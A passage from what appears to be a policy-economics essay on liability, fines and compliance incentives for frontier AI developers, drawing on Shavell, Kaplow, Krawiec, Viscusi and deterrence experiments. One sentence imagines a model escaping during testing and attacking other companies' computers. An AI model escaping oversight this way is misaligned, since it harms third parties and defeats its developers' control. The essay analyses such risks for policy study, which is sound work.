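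The discount may disappear if a firm manages its finances in its shareholders' interests. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue that such a firm would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where accident victims could claim it. Every dollar spent on care would then reduce dividends by a dollar, so shareholders would bear the full cost of care.

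### Moving assets out of reach

Dividends are only one way to keep money from future victims. A company can also place a dangerous activity in a subsidiary that owns very little, or rent expensive equipment instead of buying it. It can borrow against its property too. If a data centre secures a loan, the lender would normally be paid from the sale of the data centre before accident victims were. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused, but a parent that respects the legal separation can usually expect to keep its own assets.

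Companies can quickly change how they operate to limit their liability, as the oil industry's response to the U.S. Oil Pollution Act of 1990 shows. The law in effect removed dollar limits on liability for spills. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so take on the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Other shippers prepared to split their fleets into single-ship companies. The share of ocean-going tankers in the U.S. trade owned by such companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991, but the law cannot explain the whole increase because most of that period came before it.

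Competition can encourage companies to stay small, because a small firm that can escape its debts through bankruptcy has lower expected costs than a large one that would have to pay. Van 't Veld and colleagues show that if larger firms had no advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms would survive in a competitive industry with strict liability. Training a frontier model is too expensive for this to happen among the leading developers, but it could happen among the many smaller companies that build products with AI.

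AI legal services are one example. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies with limited funds that can serve thousands of people cheaply. One systematic error could harm far more customers than such a company could compensate. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service, though this does not protect them from claims by people who never agreed, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

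Victims may also struggle to collect from a foreign developer that owns little in the country where they were hurt, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

### How much AI developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined the finances of the main frontier AI developers as of mid-2025 to see which could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. Many of the startups plausibly could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, might have been able to raise the money from investors, but only if the disaster did not scare them away. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, was surprised to conclude that other problems were probably at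 least as important.

Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, citing Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

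Developers look more able to pay when judged by their market value. Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions of dollars. A developer valued at $2 trillion could, on paper, pay in full for the $1 trillion harm in the worked example.

However, accident victims cannot collect a company's market value. Share prices reflect the future profits investors expect, and an AI catastrophe could eliminate most of those profits by driving away customers or leading governments to shut down the company's models. If the developer's value fell by 90 percent, the victims of a $1 trillion disaster could recover at most $200 billion. They might get less, because much of an AI company's value lies in its software and the knowledge of its staff. Trout notes that such assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop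 employees from joining a competitor.

### Losses that no court imposes

Shareholders lose the value of their company in a catastrophe whether it is paid out as damages or lost through a fall in the share price. A fall in the share price therefore reduces what victims can collect more than it weakens the firm's incentive to take care. If the firm in the worked example has $50 billion that victims could collect, and a disaster would also destroy $200 billion of its business, it stands to lose $250 billion. It therefore spends about $196 million on care instead of $115 million, and its chance of an accident falls from 20 times the efficient level to 4 times.

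On this reasoning, a company that would lose $2 trillion in a $1 trillion disaster has reason to take somewhat more than efficient care. If a developer is worth $2 trillion, the argument that it has too little to lose is considerably weaker, at least for harms no larger than the company's value. The argument remains much stronger for a disaster on the scale of Covid. With the same curve and $16 trillion of harm, a company with $2 trillion to lose would accept eight times the efficient chance of an accident. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where compensation would bankrupt the company responsible. At an illustrative $5 million per death, that compensation would total $5 trillion.

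Trout thinks the standard model leaves out much of what motivates these companies, including future profits and goals other than money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not. But this is only an intuition, and it could mean either that other motives already make the two executives careful or that money has little influence on them.

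Concern for its reputation gives a company the most reason to protect its own customers. If people learn that a product is dangerous, they will pay less for it or stop buying it, even if nobody sues. Trout expects this pressure to be much weaker when the victims are strangers, as they would be if a model escaped during testing and attacked other companies' computers. If nobody can trace an attack to a model, its developer may avoid both lawsuits and the loss of customers.

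Some of the reputational damage would also fall on competitors. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer. Each company therefore has less reason to prevent such an accident than the industry as a whole does.

A high market value can also make care more expensive. If investors value a company because they expect it to lead the industry, any precaution that delays its next model may lower its share price. For a company worth $2 trillion, a delay that reduced its value by 1 percent would cost shareholders $20 billion, the same expected loss as a 1 in 100 chance of losing the entire company.

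## When a firm complies, complies on paper, or avoids finding out

In Shavell's liability model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care. AI safety laws mostly impose procedural duties instead, and whether a firm performs one depends heavily on how likely anyone is to discover a breach. Besides complying or openly breaking the rule, the firm can produce the paperwork without doing the work, avoid learning about a danger, or hide incidents that would reveal it.

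### The price of skipping a duty

Suppose that skipping a duty saves a firm c a year, that r is the yearly probability that a breach comes to light and officials penalise it, and that the penalty is F. A firm that counts only the expected penalty complies when

rF ≥ c

The smallest penalty that would make compliance worthwhile is c/r, the yearly cost of complying divided by the yearly chance of being penalised for not complying. In an invented example, safety tests cost a firm $20 million a year, and only a catastrophe would reveal that it had skipped them. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year and officials penalise the firm half the time, r is 1 in 20,000 and the penalty must be at least $400 billion. At those odds, a $1 million fine, SB 53's maximum for one violation, has an expected cost to the firm of $50 a year.

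Suppose that minor incidents would reveal the same missing tests. If the firm has a 5 percent chance of a minor incident each year, and half of these incidents lead to a penalty, r rises to 2.5 percent and a penalty of $800 million is enough. If auditors catch the breach 10 percent of the time, a penalty of $200 million is enough.

| How the breach comes to light | Yearly chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that works | Expected value of a $1 million fine |
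|---|---|---|---|
| Only through a catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 | $400 billion | $50 a year |
| Through minor incidents, a tenth of which expose the missing tests | 1 in 400 | $8 billion | $2,500 a year |
| Through minor incidents, all of which expose the missing tests | 1 in 40 | $800 million | $25,000 a year |
| Through audits | 1 in 10 | $200 million | $100,000 a year |

A single $1 million fine is too small in every row. The EU's maximum fine, €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, would be enough with the audits, but not if officials had to wait for a minor incident. Any business the firm expects to lose if it is exposed adds to F.

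A firm that runs the tests owes no penalty if a catastrophe happens anyway, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay. If testing halved the chance of a catastrophe and victims recovered damages half the time, the damages would have to reach $800 billion for the tests to be worth their cost to the firm.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) credits Gary Becker with pointing out in 1968 that a government can save money by checking less often and raising fines to match. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A firm with $50 billion has reason to run its $20 million tests only if skipping them carries at least a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of losing everything. If only a catastrophe would reveal that it skipped them, the chance is 1 in 20,000, an eighth of what is needed.

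### Which failings minor incidents expose

The required penalty falls from $400 billion to $800 million only if minor incidents expose the failing that could lead to a catastrophe. Some failings are more likely than others to be exposed this way. A developer that doesn't monitor its AI agents will probably have small accidents as a result, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and anyone who asks why the agent wasn't stopped will learn that it wasn't monitored. But a developer that never tested whether its model can help design a pathogen may have no small accident that reveals the omission, and the first sign of it could be an epidemic.

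Suppose that monitoring and pathogen testing each cost a firm $20 million a year and that the penalty for neglecting either is $1 billion. If minor incidents would expose a lack of monitoring, the expected penalty is $25 million a year, so the firm pays for monitoring. If only a catastrophe would expose a lack of pathogen testing, the expected penalty is $50,000 a year, so the firm skips the testing. The firm may then go many years with very few accidents, and officials who judged it by that record would think it careful.

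Investigators could correct much of this by checking a developer's compliance with all its safety duties after every minor incident. The missing pathogen test would then carry the same 2.5 percent yearly risk of a penalty as the missing monitoring. But officials would need the power to penalise breaches unrelated to the incident, and SB 1047's final text would have allowed this only if the breach posed an imminent threat. A developer would also have more to lose from admitting to any incident.

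### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

Economists call a penalty act-based if it punishes dangerous conduct itself, and harm-based if it applies only after an injury. In an example from Shavell, an act is worth $50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, so the act is undesirable. A harm-based penalty will deter the person only if they have at least $500 to lose, because a 10 percent chance of losing less than that would not offset the $50 benefit. An act-based penalty of $100 that is certain to follow the act will deter anyone who has at least $50.

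Act-based penalties have a greater advantage over harm-based ones when harm is rarer. If the act instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm would still be $100 and the act-based penalty would work just as well. But a harm-based penalty would deter only people with at least $500,000.

Act-based penalties require more knowledge of the risk than harm-based ones, and they create more cases. But Shavell observes that public enforcement probably uses act-based penalties more often, and typically does so in safety, environmental and financial regulation.

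If officials can fine a developer for skipping a required test only after an incident, the policy combines weaknesses of safety rules and harm-based penalties. Legislators have to decide in advance which tests are worth requiring, so they need much of the knowledge that harm-based penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. The fine also has to be enormous to deter developers, because they would pay it only after a rare event. The main remaining advantage is less administrative work, since officials examine only developers that have had an incident.

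Once legislators have chosen a duty, officials can set an act-based fine for breaching it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. They need to know only what the duty costs and how often they catch breaches. But they should leave a generous margin for error. Shavell, who developed the point with A. Mitchell Polinsky in 1994, warns against penalties that merely take away the offender's gain. Somebody who gains $1,000 by doing $1 million of harm will still make a $50 profit if the court estimates the gain at $950. Similarly, if officials think the tests cost $15 million when they really cost $20 million, and audits catch 10 percent of breaches, they might set the fine at $150 million. The firm would then save $5 million a year, on average, by skipping the tests.

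### Compliance on paper

A firm can also run its tests badly. A developer might test for dangerous abilities by asking its model only a few superficial questions, then file a report with all the expected sections.

The legal scholar Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examined American laws that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. These laws cover fields including pollution, employment discrimination, securities and health care. Under the federal sentencing guidelines she discusses, a programme could count as effective even if it had failed to prevent the offence before the court. That is reasonable, because no programme catches everything, but it leaves the court to judge a programme largely by its visible features.

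Krawiec argues that those features are easy to imitate, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt them to reduce its penalty without reducing the misconduct. An honest company wastes money too, paying for whatever features its competitors have in case a court treats their absence as a failing. She accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. But a programme may suit managers who gain from misconduct while others bear most of the losses. An AI executive whose bonus depends on an early release could be in that position.

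The compliance condition can include this option. Let k be the cost of the imitation and d the chance that an inspector who examines it recognises it as one. The firm does the real work only if

rdF ≥ c − k

Suppose real tests cost $20 million a year, an imitation costs $2 million, audits reach the firm 10 percent of the time, and auditors recognise one imitation in four. The earlier fine of $200 million is now too small, because imitation costs the firm only $7 million: $2 million plus an expected penalty of $5 million. The fine would have to be $720 million to make imitation as expensive as real tests. If auditors check only that a report exists, d, the chance that they recognise an imitation, is zero and no fine is large enough.

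SB 53 gives large developers considerable room to comply only on paper. Krawiec argues more broadly that when a law leaves its meaning open, the companies it governs and their advisers shape that meaning as officials implement and enforce it. Under SB 53, the developer also writes its own framework. If the framework promises an "appropriate" evaluation of each model, asking the model a few half-hearted questions might satisfy it.

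To make imitation unprofitable, inspectors have to judge the quality of the work. They could repeat a sample of a developer's tests, or let an outside team look for dangerous abilities that the developer missed. If this raised the chance of recognising an imitation from 25 to 90 percent, the necessary fine would fall back to $200 million. But few people have the skills for this, and each outsider with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of theft. Inspectors would also need their own view of what makes a good test, and Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet had one.

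A simpler reform would give companies no credit for compliance programmes and punish every violation in full, so courts would no longer have to judge the programmes. But a company's own investigators may find violations that nobody else would have found, and a company that must pay the full penalty for each one has less reason to employ investigators. Krawiec notes that several scholars, including Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, defended reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes.

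### Not testing so as not to know

Testing is worth paying for only if the results might change what a firm does. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it unchanged would cause $500 million in expected harm, but a $60 million repair would remove the danger. A $10 million test would reveal whether the model has the ability.

Without the test, a repair isn't worthwhile, because it costs $60 million and prevents only $50 million of expected harm. With the test, the developer makes the repair only if it finds the ability, so the total expected cost is $16 million. Testing therefore saves society $34 million.

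Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed choices of this kind and found that strict liability gives injurers the right incentive to investigate risks. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes, and can afford to, faces the same costs as society and runs the test. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court expects the developer to have known. If the court considers only what the developer did know, one that never tested was reasonable not to make a $60 million repair and owes nothing. Testing would cost it $16 million on average, so it does better by not testing.

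Limited assets can make the test worthless to the developer even under strict liability. Suppose the $500 million of expected harm is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, and the developer has $50 billion in assets. Releasing a dangerous model then costs the developer only $50 million in expected damages, which is less than the price of the repair. The developer would release the model unrepaired whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the test.

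Legal duties that depend on what a firm knows can further discourage testing. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may have to explain the omission if its own framework promised one. Firms have even more reason not to test if jurors are harsher on a company that studied a risk and went ahead than on one that never studied it.

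Courts can remove the advantage of ignorance by holding a developer to what a competent test would have revealed. In the example, the developer would then face $50 million in expected damages even if it hadn't tested, so it would choose to test. But the court has to work out what a test that nobody ran would have shown, and because it already knows what went wrong, it may conclude too readily that the danger was easy to find. How thoroughly a firm looked is also hard to prove. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't readily observe and so can't easily include in a standard of care.

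Alternatively, legislators can require the test and punish a firm for skipping it, whatever the test would have found. A penalty of only c/r is then enough to make the firm test, but the firm may respond with a test designed to find nothing. Promising that officials won't use the results against the firm would reduce its fear of a thorough test, but would also deny accident victims useful evidence.

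When officials understand a danger better than the firm does, they can also tell the firm about it. Shavell considers an insecticide whose user doesn't know that it causes cancer, though the state does. The state could restrict the insecticide, or inform the user and rely on the threat of liability to deter careless use. After such a warning, an AI developer could hardly plead ignorance, but the state would first need the staff and access to find the danger.

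### Hiding incidents

According to Kaplow and Shavell, a firm that has had an incident will report it if the penalty after reporting is no more than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of discovery. Hit-and-run laws apply this reasoning by punishing drivers for leaving the scene as well as for any harm they caused.

Kaplow and Shavell show that a government can encourage reporting, without making people less careful, by charging a lower penalty to those who report. If hiding an incident carries a 20 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, someone who causes one and hides it expects to lose $200,000. If the government charges those who report $200,000, they have the same reason to avoid incidents, and officials no longer have to spend money finding those incidents. The same holds when harm is accidental, such as when a factory has a chemical leak despite taking precautions.

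The $200,000 also limits how much the government can charge a firm that reports an incident. If officials use a report to impose a much larger penalty for the safety breach behind the incident, firms will go back to hiding incidents. To charge more and still get reports, the government has to discover more hidden incidents or punish hiding more severely.

Publicity can cost a firm far more than the official penalty. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites research by Cavusoglu and colleagues, who found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a developer worth $100 billion, that would be $2.1 billion. If the developer lost this sum whenever an incident became public, and had an 80 percent chance of keeping a hidden incident secret, the fine for hiding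 it would have to reach $8.4 billion to make reporting worthwhile.

Hiding incidents also weakens the threat of penalties for skipping precautions. A minor incident is easier to hide than a catastrophe because only a few employees may know about it. If concealment cut the share of minor incidents that end in a penalty from one in two to one in twenty, the penalty needed to make the firm run its $20 million tests would rise from $800 million to $8 billion. Managers are also tempted to hide weaknesses in their accounting controls, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to assess in their annual reports.

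Firms would lose much less by reporting incidents if the reports were kept confidential. Some European laws that Laube and Böhme describe require companies to report to an authority rather than to the public, and the authority can then warn other firms. But confidentiality harms customers, who may go on using a product without knowing about the incident, and victims who never learn whom to sue.

Heavier fines for unreported incidents have a different drawback if, as Laube and Böhme assume, an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. If the auditor fines every such firm, it will punish some honest ones whose detection systems failed, but fining only those proved to have known gives firms a reason to detect less. Even on optimistic assumptions about how far reporting reduces losses, Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to find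 a penalty level at which a reporting law does more good than harm.

Fines for every unreported incident encourage firms to look for incidents, but firms may fund the search by spending less on prevention. In a second model, described in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) find that firms subject to a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some methods of enforcement can shift spending back to prevention. They also identify conditions in which the duty leaves society better off. A reporting duty for frontier AI might be justified despite some of this distortion, because a minor incident may be the only warning officials get before a major one.

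Whistleblowers can supply evidence that an audit lacks, because employees may know what their managers knew and when. SB 53's protections for safety staff therefore raise the chance of discovery and can also help officials punish deliberate concealment without fining a developer for an honest oversight. But an employee can't report an incident that the company never set up a system to detect.

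## Experiments on hindsight and on responses to unlikely penalties

The calculations so far assume that a firm multiplies a penalty by its probability, and that courts and officials correctly judge afterwards whether a precaution was worth taking. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. Once people know an accident has happened, they tend to think it was easy to foresee, which makes punishment more likely. Before an accident, many people treat a 1 percent chance of loss as zero.

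### Judging a precaution after a flood

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand after learning that it happened. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested its effect on findings of negligence. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a half-hour slide show, with recorded testimony, about a new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could lodge under the bridge and flood nearby property. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

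Twenty-five of the students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical evidence as jurors in a case where the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had then damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known at the time. Six of the 25 planners (24 percent) chose to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

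The judge also told about half of the jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the 25 jurors who heard it, 14 found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not hear it. In earlier studies, researchers had reduced the bias by making people state reasons why something else might have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to do the same.

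They expect hindsight bias to make potential defendants spend too much on safety. That would be welcome for rare catastrophes, where the usual problem is too little care, but the effect is limited. If hindsight made officials penalise every breach that a catastrophe revealed, instead of half, the penalty needed in the previous section's example would fall only from $400 billion to $200 billion, still more than most firms could pay.

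Hindsight also matters less when a breach is a question of fact, such as whether a developer published a required report. It could matter a good deal if a developer's safety framework promises "appropriate" testing, because somebody has to decide after the disaster what was appropriate.

The size of the disaster may affect that decision too. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes research in which mock jurors considered the severity of an injury when deciding whether the defendant was liable, although in principle severity should affect only the amount of damages. Jurors might therefore judge a developer more harshly after a catastrophe than after a minor accident caused by the same lapse.

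Some of this harshness may be justified, because an accident is evidence of how dangerous an activity was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome shows about the earlier risk. Suppose a judge thinks a developer's model was equally likely to have had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in its first year. If the disaster happens that year, the higher figure becomes 100 times as plausible as the lower one. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors had less excuse for changing their estimates, since they had the same evidence as the planners. A court judging an AI developer would probably know less than the developer had known, so the disaster would give the court new evidence about the earlier risk.

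The students in the drawbridge experiment decided alone, and the judge did not tell them that the bakery had to prove its case. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that most lawsuits settle before trial, so their outcomes depend largely on what individual lawyers and clients predict. Whether such findings justify changing the law is a separate dispute. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued, largely from hindsight bias, that juries are bad at setting punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Lempert criticised their argument in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

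### Punishing a company for studying the risk

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. According to Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the award was so large partly because the company had explicitly compared the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design. Another jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and died. Chrysler had decided that the risk was too small to justify a stronger door latch, which would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thinks that jurors in such cases compare the small cost per vehicle with the death that occurred, and give little weight to how unlikely that death was beforehand.

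He tested this with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who considered an imaginary car accident. They were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had done a risk analysis before deciding against a safety improvement. They also awarded more if the company had placed a higher value on safety in its analysis, apparently because they used that value as a starting point for the award.

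This can punish the more careful of two companies. Suppose one car maker will spend up to $5 million to prevent a death and another only $1 million. The first will make many improvements that the second rejects. But if both turn down the same very expensive repair and somebody dies, the first may be ordered to pay more.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising, given the outrage when the public learned that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto after weighing its costs and benefits. In two later experiments by Viscusi (2002), reported in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost. The size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented, and model jury instructions intended to produce efficient awards did not work.

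Judges may assess risk better than jurors do. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), Viscusi reported that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens, whose errors were especially large when an accident was unlikely but would cause very large losses. The findings about jurors apply mainly to American damages suits, since officials rather than juries impose the EU's fines.

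In such a suit, a developer's candid estimate that its model has a small chance of helping someone make a pathogen could become the most damaging document in the case. This gives developers another reason not to test, beyond those in the previous section. Suppose a study of the risk leads to changes that halve the chance of an accident, but the written analysis more than doubles the award if one happens. The developer's expected damages are then higher than they would have been without the study. The developer could also do the study without writing down any numbers, but that would make its reasoning harder for everyone to check, including its own staff.

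The effect should be weaker when a study leads the developer to remove the danger completely, because there is then no accident for a jury to consider. It disappears when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer whether or not it had studied the risk, because the developer can't lose more than everything it owns. A risk analysis is therefore most likely to count against a developer after accidents it could survive, which are unfortunately also the ones officials might hope to learn from.

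### Small chances of large losses

A firm that pays for a precaution, like someone buying insurance, accepts a small, certain cost to avoid an unlikely loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid for insurance with real money at stake. When the possible loss was $4 and its probability was well above 1 percent, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. This split appeared again when the possible loss was $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds.

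An unlikely penalty might divide developers in the same way, and extra care by some would not make up for neglect by others. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten developers has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if it takes no care and 0.1 percent if it takes efficient care. If all ten take efficient care, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year. If five ignore the penalty and the other five spend enough to reduce their risk to zero, the expected number is 0.05, five times as high.

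*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people again wanted to pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts, so small stakes do not seem to explain the split. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. This is mildly encouraging, because nobody can give an AI developer an exact probability of catastrophe.

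*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), a set of laboratory studies, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of its two proposed explanations is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. If executives think this way, a heavier fine will not change their behaviour while the chance of paying it stays below the threshold, so officials would have to make detection more likely.

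### Raising the fine or raising the odds

Other experiments compare these two options directly. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 University of Queensland students decide in each of 30 rounds whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, and violating it risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the fine and the chance of inspection, often keeping the expected fine the same, and paid each student according to one randomly chosen round.

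Overall, raising the fine deterred more violations than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection. In one set of rounds, complying cost $5 and the expected fine was $4. When the students faced a 40 percent chance of a $10 fine, 49 percent complied, compared with only 17 percent when they faced a 60 percent chance of a $6.67 fine. Economic theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, and 83 percent of the students did, according to a separate test. Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, also found that people who dislike risk are deterred more by severity.

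However, the advantage of heavy fines was less clear at the lowest chances of inspection in Friesen's experiment. With the same $4 expected fine, cutting the chance of inspection to 20 percent and raising the fine to $20 reduced compliance from 49 to 33 percent, although the reversal was weaker among the 90 students who made no obvious mistakes elsewhere. With an expected fine of $2, compliance was 21 percent under a 10 percent chance of a $20 fine and 19 percent under a 20 percent chance of a $10 fine, a difference that could easily be random. The lowest nonzero chance of inspection in the experiment was 10 percent.

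*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced a temptation to break a rule. Frequent small fines prevented more violations than rare large ones with the same expected value, even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage was greatest when inspections were rare and disappeared when inspections were moderately likely.

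The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if people treat odds they read differently from odds they learn through experience. Friesen's students knew the exact chance of inspection before each decision. People who learn by repeatedly breaking a rule usually find that nothing happens, and they start to give the rare fine too little weight. A frontier developer is more like the second group. If skipping a test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident each year, the developer has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without one.

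Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) tested a chance of detection much closer to that. They let people report their own scores on a five-minute quiz and checked only some of the reports. When the chance of a check was 1 percent, increasing the punishment did not noticeably reduce cheating, even when cheaters could lose their own money. Raising the chance of a check worked better, though not every increase reduced cheating. The 1 percent result is the most relevant of these to harm-triggered enforcement.

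### Liability rules in the laboratory

In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues tested the liability model itself, including injurers who could not pay in full. They recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, 180 of whom earned a place in the main experiment by doing sums. In each round, a potential injurer with about 40 units of money faced a 5 percent chance of causing an accident in which another student would lose all their money. Spending one unit reduced the chance to 1 percent. The victim had either 30 units, which the injurer could always repay, or 50, which the injurer could never repay in full.

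The table gives the average share of decisions in which students paid for the precaution.

| Rule | Injurer could pay in full | Injurer could not pay in full | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 100% |

Liability clearly increased care, but by much less than the model predicts, because the students already took care in about half of the decisions without it. They may have cared about the victim, who was sitting in the same room. Without liability, students who described themselves as more selfish paid for the precaution less often, and liability seems to have worked mainly by changing those students' behaviour.

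The injurers' inability to pay in full made no significant difference, but they could always cover at least 70 percent of the harm. Under strict liability, spending one unit to cut the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points is worthwhile for anyone with more than 25 units to lose. Under negligence the threshold is 20 units, for the reason given in the section on firms that cannot pay. The injurers always had at least 35 units, so the model predicted full care under both rules. By comparison, the firm with $50 billion in the earlier example could cover only 5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when they could pay for so little of the harm.

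People also seem to take more care when the money they would owe goes to the victim. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) had 154 students choose how much to spend on preventing an accident that would cost another participant 300 points. On average, students spent 49 points when they would owe nothing if an accident happened, 99 when they would owe a 270-point fine that went to charity, and 125 when they would owe the same sum to the victim. A purely selfish person would have spent 45 points in either of the last two cases. However, the accidents were common, with a 20 percent chance of one even at the maximum spending.

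A legal duty may have some effect even when the expected penalty is too small to deter a selfish person. *Laws and Norms* describes an experiment that tested liability rules, some enforced this weakly and others perfectly, and found that liability rules strengthened people's concern for others. This is some reason to think a law like SB 53 could make developers more careful than its $1 million fines alone would suggest, provided the people making the decisions share that concern.

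### From students to company boards

The hindsight findings probably apply more directly to real cases than the deterrence findings do, because jurors are ordinary adults and Viscusi's participants were eligible to serve on juries. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons and other physicians judging medical cases, so expertise does not seem to remove it.

Company directors differ from students in ways that matter for deterrence. The sums at stake in the experiments were small: Angelova's participants earned an average of €8.65, and Friesen's about 30 Australian dollars. Directors also decide in groups, take legal advice and can pay specialists to estimate a risk, which could make them less likely to treat a 1 percent chance as zero. Concern for victims made half of the unregulated decisions in Jena careful, but it may be weaker among directors, who rarely meet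 the people their product might injure and are spending shareholders' money.

Friesen defends using students partly because many will become the managers who make compliance decisions. But the choice of participants can reverse a result. In a price-fixing experiment by Block and Gerety (1995), which Friesen cites, students responded more to heavier fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. Nobody has shown which group the leaders of an AI company resemble. Founders whose careers depend on a risky technology may well tolerate more risk than the average undergraduate.

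Experiments also can't easily reproduce the very low probabilities that matter most. If each careless decision had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, a thousand participants making ten such decisions each would cause one accident on average. An executive's experience would be even less informative, because someone who runs a company for five years while it faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no disaster in that time. The savings on safety will probably also have helped to fund the executive's bonuses.

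## Evidence from pollution, oil drilling and workplace safety

Companies that bury waste, drill for oil or run dangerous machinery have money at stake, and regulators have recorded their accidents for decades. Economists can therefore check whether these companies behave as Shavell's model predicts. They can rarely assign liability rules at random, so they usually look for a change in the law that affected some companies and not others, and compare the two groups before and after it. The studies examine whether companies take less care when they can avoid paying for an accident, and whether checking on companies beforehand makes them safer.

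### Small firms and strict liability

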